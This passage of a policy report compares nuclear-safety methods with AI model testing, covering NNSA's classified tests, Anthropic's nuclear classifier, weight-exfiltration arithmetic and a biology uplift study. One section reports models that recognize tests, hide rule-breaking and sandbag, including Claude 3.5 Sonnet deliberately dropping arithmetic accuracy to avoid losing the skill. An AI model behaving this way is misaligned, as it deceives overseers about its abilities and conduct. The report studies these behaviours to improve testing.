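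The danger also depends on the setting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that testers often cannot tell from a model alone whether its output will do harm. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Their argument is strong for everyday misuse but weaker for nuclear weapons design, where the information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

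Other parts of the nuclear method transfer better. DOE's analysts must estimate the effects of an accident as if no safety controls were in place. For AI, the equivalent is to grade a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Companies already do something similar. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its capability levels by the risk a model would pose without additional safeguards. This makes sense because users regularly find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the model can remove them with further training.

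As the framework points out, AI has no agreed hazard scale, but one could build on companies' existing safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which share the idea of capability thresholds that trigger new protections. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one.

The biosafety levels would be a better template than the nuclear categories. Experts assign laboratory work to one of four levels by judging how severe a disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do, so they do not need a common unit of measurement. Government experts could probably rank AI dangers the same way within six months. They would have to settle hard cases by judgment, which companies could dispute more easily than a quantity in curies.

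Tests that could reliably place a model on the scale would take longer to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for federal rules, warns that severe-risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist" and will probably take several years to develop. If the agencies published the levels before the tests were ready, companies would have to meet requirements that nobody could yet check well.

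### Accounting for something a thief can copy

Material accounting works because a thief who takes plutonium leaves less behind. A thief can copy a model's weights (its parameters) without removing anything, so the inventory difference is zero.

A copy of an AI model is also easy to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in a little over two hours.

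However, a company can measure the data leaving its servers. Suppose a server that answers users' questions normally sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second. If the company caps the server's outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need about 19 months to send out a terabyte. Anthropic included early limits of this kind in the security measures it announced in May 2025. But a thief who controlled 1,000 servers could send a different piece from each and finish in 14 hours, so the company would have to add up the traffic from all its servers, much as nuclear accountants add up inventory differences over many periods.

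Even perfect control over a model's weights would not keep its abilities inside the company, because a rival can train a new model on its answers. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Representative Maloy, said DeepSeek had put "millions and millions of questions" to American models, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Some of this copying happens through ordinary customer traffic, so an inventory of weights could not detect it.

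Chips suit the method much better. They are physical, expensive and hard to make, and each can have a serial number. In his essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that computation is far easier to control than software's capabilities. Under his plan, chip operators would report the total computation to a US agency. A cluster that could perform 10^18 operations a second would face stricter checks, including a requirement to get regular permission from a remote controller.

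An auditor could then balance computation much as DOE balances plutonium. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Over 100 days, at full speed, they could perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 operations

If the chips are busy 40% of the time, they perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The company's records account for 1.2 × 10^26, which leaves 0.5 × 10^26 unexplained. If the auditor knows the busy time only to within 5 percentage points, the error is about 0.2 × 10^26. The gap is more than twice the error, so it deserves an explanation, although it is only half of what a secret training run of 10^26 operations would need.

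As with plutonium, the method gets weaker as the amount to be accounted for grows. For a company with 500,000 chips, the same 5 points amount to about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to hide two such runs. The auditor would need to measure more accurately or divide the chips into smaller accounts.

Random inspections could help. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would check the snapshots on a sample of chips against the developer's training records. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would occupy about 29,000 chips, or 5.8% of a fleet of 500,000. A random sample of 51 chips from that fleet would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in the run, according to the formula that DOE's sites use for sealed containers. Chipmakers would first have to build tamper-resistant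 snapshots into their products, and inspectors would need access to data centers that the developer might not have declared.

Accounting for chips would show who could train a large model, but not what a finished model can do. The Energy Department would also have no obvious role in it, since the Commerce Department administers export controls on chips.

### Watching a model after release

A warhead in storage changes slowly, through chemistry and radiation. People can get more out of a released AI model by finding better prompts, attaching new tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). Prompts and tools do this without changing the model's weights. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such techniques and found that most improved performance on the relevant tasks by as much as a fivefold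 increase in training compute would have. On those tasks, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, well under the usual legal threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

A single test before release goes out of date, so the nuclear practice of re-examining the stockpile every year is worth copying. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that Cantwell wants continuous independent testing. The developer commitments in *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) include monitoring, outside evaluators and updates to a model's safety report. But a yearly cycle would be too slow for AI. Testers would need to test a model again whenever its developer added a major tool or researchers published a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

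Technicians need to inspect several warheads of each type because individual warheads differ slightly. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so testers need only one, but they must choose among an enormous number of possible prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, they would need to try about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding one that does. Attackers improve prompts that nearly work and share those that succeed, rather than choosing at random. Random sampling can find accidental faults at a known rate, but finding what skilled attackers would find takes equally skilled testers.

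Inspectors can take a defective warhead out of service, and a company can withdraw or repair a model that runs only on its own servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Most of the useful testing of such a model therefore has to come before release, and it has to allow for improvements that outsiders will make later.

Testing at release can also be too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that a company may learn from its own tests that a model is too dangerous to release. By then the model exists, and someone could steal it. This favors examiners who see models during development over a laboratory that receives only finished ones.

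### Margin and uncertainty in a capability test

The weapons laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty is easy to apply to a test of an AI model. Imagine that experts consider a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of difficult tasks, and that the model completes 35%. The margin, M, is 15 percentage points. If the uncertainty, U, is 10 points, then

M/U = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5

and the model passes, though not comfortably. Now suppose the testers realize that they may have missed some of the model's ability and raise the uncertainty to 20 points:

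M/U = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

The model no longer passes, even though its score has not changed. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance that the model's true ability reaches the danger threshold has risen from about 7% to about 23%.

A larger test would not solve this. With independent tasks, the random error in a score of 35% is about 10 points if the test has 23 tasks. The error from missed ability must then be about 17 points to bring the total to 20, if the two errors are independent. Adding tasks reduces only the random part:

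| Test | Random error | Error from missed ability | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 tasks, assuming no missed ability | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 23 tasks, allowing for missed ability | 10 | 17.3 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 400 tasks, allowing for missed ability | 2.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 0.86 |

Even this calculation overstates the margin, because it treats missed ability as an error that could raise or lower the score. Better prompting and tools mostly raise scores. If testers expect such improvements to add 10 points, the margin falls from 15 to 5, and the ratio is only 0.5 even with the original uncertainty.

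The method would at least make testers state how much of a model's ability they think their tests missed. They could estimate this by fine-tuning the model, giving it better tools and measuring how much its score rises. But AI testers have nothing like the archive of nuclear tests, and only a record of catastrophes would show the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The 50% in the example is therefore a judgment, and U should include its uncertainty too.

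The nuclear laboratories' practice of checking each other's work carries over more directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on some of each other's released models. Two government teams could separately test the same new model and compare results only at the end. A large gap between their scores would be good evidence that one team had missed something, while similar scores would be weaker evidence that neither had, since both might have missed the same problem.

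### Models that recognize a test

Unlike plutonium, which weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present, AI models can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness."

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models had to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models did better on transcripts that showed a model using tools to carry out a task, the kind of test that matters most for autonomous systems.

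Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research, a testing organization, and OpenAI, examines models that secretly break rules or withhold information. Special training cut the rate of such covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to mention a test and more common when they removed such mentions. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model recognizing the test.

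In a related 2025 experiment, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen no serious misconduct in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6 but had declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked on being tested. The *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

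These findings are mostly about how models behave, whereas nuclear and biological tests measure what a model can do. A model could distort those results too by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2024, Apollo gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents explaining that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. No one had told it to do badly, although its instructions stressed a goal that depended on its being deployed.

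A team led by the UK AI Security Institute then examined whether testers could catch sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group trained some models to underperform, and another group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Asking the questions in different ways did not solve the problem. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the hidden ability every time. However, it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

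That last problem matters little to a tester who wants to know only the model's highest ability. The result favors letting the department's testers retrain a model rather than only ask it questions. Retraining also requires a demonstration to train on, so somebody must know how to do the task correctly. In nuclear weapons design, that would mean people with clearances.

All the nuclear measurements rely on the assumption that errors do not depend on whether a test is under way. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, breaks that assumption. Repeating a biased test many times makes the wrong answer look more precise. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison than anything in the nuclear program, because their software detected the standard laboratory test and cut emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the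 road. AI testers can likewise make their tests resemble real use and study records of actual use. They can also look at activity inside the model.

Researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may not remain possible. Irwin reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than earlier models. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model may have failed to recognize the test, or it may have recognized it without leaving readable evidence.

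### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the essential materials were scarce and easy to track. AI is largely software, which companies around the world develop for commercial reasons. Horowitz and Kahn prefer rules for particular uses of AI.

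Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think trying to keep powerful models in a few hands would fail and leave society dependent on a few companies and their defenses. They prefer to make likely targets harder to attack, for example by using AI to find software flaws. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes a similar argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard compares models to general-purpose computers, which nobody can guarantee to be harmless, and warns that strict controls would entrench the dominance of a few companies.

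These objections are strongest against limits on who may have a model. Testing alone does not impose such limits, but the top level of a hazard scale would almost certainly require developers to guard the weights, which would rule out publishing them. Howard's objection would then apply in full to the most capable open models.

Other critics cite nuclear regulation as an example to avoid. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed excessive caution for stopping the spread of nuclear power and opposed treating AI the same way. DOE's system partly addresses this objection, because it exempts facilities below Category 3 from the full safety analysis. An AI scale could similarly exempt most models, depending on where officials set the thresholds. The dispute over DOE's latest thresholds shows that officials would face pressure to move them.

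Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is one supporter of the comparison who has replied. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that some outcomes, such as human extinction, would be so terrible that they deserve special attention even if they are unlikely. That is a good reason to test models, but it does not rest on nuclear technology or favor nuclear methods over any others.

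Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) answers the point about scarce materials more directly. Baker looked at how countries check each other's compliance with nuclear agreements and considered AI development that depends on thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms with enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. His argument depends on large training runs still needing many chips, and it weakens each time someone reproduces an ability with fewer of them.

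## How the department tests a model for nuclear weapons knowledge

The Energy Department has a stronger case for testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge than for any other danger, because US law keeps the correct answers from AI companies. A company can pay virologists to write a biology test or hackers to write a computer security test, but it cannot buy a full test of nuclear weapons knowledge because the people who know the answers may not share them with colleagues who lack clearances.

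### Why a company cannot grade its own test

The restriction goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In that law, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on atomic information and named the information Restricted Data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The 1954 act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified, which now includes most of the science behind power reactors. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified" because, unlike other government secrets, it is secret without any official deciding to classify it.

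Under the department's regulations, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must decide in writing whether information generated privately in the United States, outside government contracts, is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the decision. Two officials cannot rule on millions of chatbot answers, so the legal status of a commercial model's answer about weapons design will usually remain unsettled.

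The courts have not settled the question either. In 1979 the government won a temporary order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which a writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. About six months later other publications printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

A company's uncleared staff have no classified documents to check a model's answers against. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not solve the problem. Federal regulations forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. For example, if ten claims online conflict, an expert's confirmation would show readers which one is true. The designer's general duty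 to protect Restricted Data would also apply to a model's answers.

A company can still write a test from public textbooks. OpenAI did so for its o3-mini model, and acknowledged in January 2025 that it had used no classified information and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with DOE. A public test can show whether a model knows as much nuclear physics as a good graduate student, but not whether it can work out what the government keeps secret.

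### From a secure computer to a usable result

NNSA keeps its test procedure secret, but the classification rules, a 2024 presidential memorandum and Anthropic's accounts of its own tests reveal the main steps.

Testers cannot type classified questions into a company's ordinary website, because that would disclose the questions to the company. They need a copy of the model on computers approved for classified work. For a pilot in 2024, Anthropic turned to its existing partner Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Amazon already ran cloud computing for classified government work.

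Data can enter such a system much more easily than it can leave. The company can deliver a new version of its model, but the logs of questions and answers stay inside. If testers retrain a copy on Restricted Data, that copy must stay too, since it might output that data. The company also takes a risk by putting its most valuable property, the model's weights, on someone else's machines, so the two sides need a contract that specifies who may use the weights and who deletes them afterwards.

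Specialists with security clearances write the questions and the answer key. The questions are sensitive too, because they would show an outsider which topics weapons experts think are worth asking about. Keeping them secret also makes the test more reliable. Questions from public tests spread across the internet and end up in training data, so a high score may show only that a model was trained on the test.

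Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but testers have to allow for guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses every answer will average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Guessing could easily produce a score of 30%, but is very unlikely to produce 40%. Testers can add questions with public answers as a check. A model that fails those as well may be refusing to cooperate or have too little knowledge of physics to be worth testing further.

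A program can put every question to the model many times and compare the responses with the answer key. For longer written answers, a second model inside the same secure system can do a first round of grading while specialists check a sample. Automated tests are quick to repeat when a developer delivers a new version. Human red teamers are slower, but they can pursue a half-correct idea that a fixed key would mark wrong, and they can judge whether a series of harmless-looking answers adds up to something useful. Few people have the knowledge to do this work, and many of those who do also maintain warheads.

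Grading takes judgment because a correct answer may be public knowledge, and a confident mistake may even hinder someone trying to build a bomb. Testers worry about answers that are both correct and secret, and about answers that combine scattered public facts into something workable. A correct secret answer is itself classified, so a trained reviewer must check it against the department's guides.

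NNSA then has to tell the developer something useful without handing over the graded test, because a grade on even one answer would reveal whether that answer is correct. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company.

The developer therefore has to fix a problem without knowing its details. If NNSA warns that a model is too helpful on some subject, the developer can block the whole subject, but that would also block students and reactor engineers. It can instead ask for hints at a lower level of classification. It could also get clearances for a few employees to read the full results inside the secure facility, but they could not explain the details to the colleagues who train the model.

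### The 2024 testing order and its repeal

On October 24, 2024, President Biden ordered the department to turn such tests into a standing service. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, he gave DOE 120 days to seek to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA would do most of the work, in close coordination with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the National Security Agency. It was to build or obtain:

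- computers for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats
- automated evaluations, with regular updates
- an interface through which people could red-team a model
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models to the test site quickly and securely, including government models, companies' private models and models with published weights

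Once NNSA had a frontier model at the right level of classification, it was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days. Testers would examine the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve its performance. The department would report its findings to the president every year.

The design was sensible because unclassified tests are cheap to repeat and their results are easier to share, so NNSA could use them to decide which models needed the slower classified tests. Testing a fine-tuned copy also reduces the chance that refusals or deliberate underperformance will hide an ability. But Biden's order gave NNSA no power to demand a model from a company, and its instruction to "seek to develop" a capability was weaker than a requirement to have one. The 120 days ended on February 21, 2025, a month into President Trump's second term.

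Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the memorandum, NSM-25, in force until June 5, 2026. On that date, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance, which ended the order to build a nuclear testing capability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns nuclear testing, so the testing order seems to have ended only because it was part of the memorandum.

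The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent order. It mostly covers how the government should buy and use AI, and most of its testing provisions concern whether those systems work reliably and securely. Trump assigned the drafting of standard test methods to the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. The energy secretary has smaller roles. One is to help develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced American AI from theft and copying. These partnerships may include joint red teaming. Another is to help plan access to computing for national security, including a test range for AI.

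Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The annex could contain a new order to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge, but people without a security clearance can't know whether it does.

NNSA can continue testing without such an order. NSPM-11 does not change agencies' legal powers, and NNSA's work with Anthropic began six months before NSM-25 existed. The Department of Energy still says on its website that it is developing adversarial tests of AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it gives no results. The department also takes part in the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group that CAISI leads. As far as is publicly known, however, NNSA's deadlines and yearly report no longer apply, and a future administrator could end the work without breaking any known instruction. The ATOMIC Act would put such testing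 into law.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented tests are of Anthropic's models. In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for harmful nuclear purposes, such as developing weapons. The pilot later moved to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic told Axios that it believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before.

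Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot, although it planned to share results with scientific laboratories and other organizations, the news site Firstpost reported. The pilot showed that a company and a weapons agency could run a test together, but the public does not know how many questions NNSA asked, how Claude scored or whether any answer contained Restricted Data.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

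Secrecy was again a problem in testing the classifier, this time for both sides. NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so they used artificial conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

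Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. The company was already using it on some of Claude's traffic, and offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described a tool that could distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

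In late February 2026 Trump disrupted the partnership by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available at the time across Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

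The outcome of that review is unclear. The White House later began to repair relations with Anthropic, but they had worsened again by mid-June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." Officials could therefore probably keep testing Claude even if the government had stopped buying it. The episode shows that a dispute unrelated to testing can easily harm a voluntary arrangement.

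### What the classifier's figures show

In the test on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. Overall, Anthropic reports, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures make it possible to work out roughly how many prompts of each kind the test contained. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of those. If h is the concerning share of the test set, then

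1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

With 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign nuclear conversations, but a test of that size cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such conversations would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 81 attempts, according to the formula that DOE's sites use for sampling sealed containers.

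Such a rate would matter a great deal in practice, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning, and that the classifier has a false alarm rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 98,980 | 99,980 |

Only about one flag in 54 would point to a real problem. A person or another program would have to sort through the rest.

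When Anthropic put the classifier to use, it mistakenly flagged conversations about current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second program, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that some of its red teamers sent to Claude during routine tests. The red teamers did not know that the classifier was running.

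Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well on real traffic, but it published no detection or false alarm rate for real use. The red teamers' prompts are better evidence than the artificial test, because nobody wrote them to suit the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, and professional testers may not write like a patient foreign scientist. The 94.8% figure may also overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and if the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the result partly measures how well the classifier had adapted to them.

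The classifier estimates what a conversation is about, and would flag a request for weapons help even if Claude's reply were nonsense. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, but it is evidence that NNSA can turn secret knowledge into advice that an uncleared company can use.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that Claude has dangerous nuclear knowledge. According to the institute, Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater." She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets.

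Her argument has some force, because Anthropic has published nothing to show that Claude could have helped anyone. But people can sometimes work out secrets they have never seen. In 1964 Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, in what it called the Nth Country Experiment. By 1967 they had produced a credible design, according to a heavily redacted report on the project.

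That took trained scientists almost three years, and making the fissile material for a weapon is harder than designing one. But a model that could do some of their reasoning would be a concern even if it had been trained only on public documents. NNSA runs its classified tests to find out whether such a model exists, so Khlaaf's doubt is a reason to run them and to publish more about them.

### Few nuclear results in system cards

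Developers' system cards contain little about NNSA's tests. In the *System card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it relied on NNSA for nuclear and radiological tests, ran none of its own and did not publish the results. The card's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks consists almost entirely of biological tests, such as virology tasks and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Readers can compare the biological scores with thresholds and with other models' scores, but for nuclear weapons they have only Anthropic's statement that a test took place.

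Nuclear risk then became less prominent in Anthropic's reporting. In February 2026, its card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, covers four priority dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Nuclear weapons are not among them. By September, the weapons section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered only chemical and biological weapons.

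NNSA may still be testing Claude despite the change. Anthropic says that the risk report concentrates on the dangers it ranks highest, and it may have decided that scarce fissile material makes nuclear weapons a smaller risk than biological ones. It may also be leaving the subject to the government. But Anthropic credits its September models with better "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning," which could let a model work out weapons information it has never read. Outsiders cannot learn from the section on weapons whether NNSA has tested those models.

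### Secrecy and accountability

NNSA has good reasons to keep much of this work secret. Publishing the questions would reveal what weapons designers consider important, and publishing the graded answers would reveal Restricted Data. Even a summary can do harm, because announcing that one company's model was unusually good at some part of weapons design would tell people who want to build a weapon which model to use.

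The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* also warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats may create "information and attention hazards": they could teach something dangerous or draw attention to a dangerous idea that few people had noticed. The forum therefore releases its own material only after experts have reviewed it.

Nobody outside the project can check the tests. The questions might be so easy that every model looks alarming, or so narrow that every model looks safe. Testers might have tried only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and mistaken its refusals for ignorance. Anthropic and NNSA also both have reasons to praise the project, since Anthropic markets itself as a careful company and NNSA wants a larger role in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting what AI systems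 produce entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The same objection applies to a government test whose results the public must take on trust.

The argument for secrecy is decisive for the questions, answers and detailed scores, but much weaker for everything else. NNSA could publish which models it tested and when, how many questions it used, whether it tested versions without safeguards, how long the red teamers worked and what kind of expert it compared the model with. Readers could then judge how thorough the test was. None of these details would help anyone build a weapon, though NNSA might need to delay naming the models until developers had fixed any problems.

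Independent reviewers with clearances could examine the rest. JASON and the National Academies have already reviewed the department's warhead assessments this way. A similar panel could see the questions, repeat some of the tests and report publicly on whether the method is sound.

Until something of this kind exists, Congress has little public evidence for deciding whether to expand the testing, though members of the relevant committees can ask for classified briefings.

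## Whether the laboratories can test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

Most of the proposals would have the department test for much more than nuclear knowledge, and the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* are just as broad. Outside nuclear weapons, however, the department is not the only body legally allowed to know the right answers. To justify a leading role there, its laboratories need skills or equipment that other testers lack.

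### Biology and chemistry

DOE's national laboratories have long worked on biology and biodefense. DOE helped start the Human Genome Project, and Los Alamos and Livermore developed air monitors to detect a biological attack. But the health agencies have at least as much relevant expertise. The National Institutes of Health conducts and funds research on infectious diseases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps decide who in the United States may hold the most dangerous pathogens. CDC and the Army run laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, while DOE has none.

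The department's best-documented test of AI in biology is a small study that Los Alamos ran with OpenAI, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does with a model than without it. Most biology tests measure what a model knows by asking it questions, but this study tested whether a model could help an untrained person do practical work. The researchers argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge in biology, and that governments cannot control biological materials the way they control fissile material.

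The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each volunteer had about three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The procedure is common and safe, but uses some of the same skills as more dangerous work. Anyone who failed could try once more.

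| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first try | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two tries | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instruments confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but the study was far too small to show that ChatGPT was the reason. Four people finished on the first try. If the same four would have finished with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time.

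A standard formula gives the number of people a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, as on the first try, the number would be

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)² ≈ 20

If they were 60% and 80%, as after two tries, each group would need about 80 people. The smaller difference may be more relevant, because a determined attacker would try again.

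The study also had problems that more volunteers would not solve. Experts helped people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rates in both groups. The task was also too easy for a model to help much, since most of the internet-only group finished it within two tries. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the work a pilot. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary published five months before the paper, presented the findings as showing ways that AI can improve novices' skills, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with such an effect.

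When the researchers announced the project in 2024, they planned to use GPT-4o, which could see and speak. In early trials, people found the voice and video distracting, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to o1, which largely solved that problem, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. The red button errors suggested that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment could be a safeguard, but such refusals would also frustrate many students.

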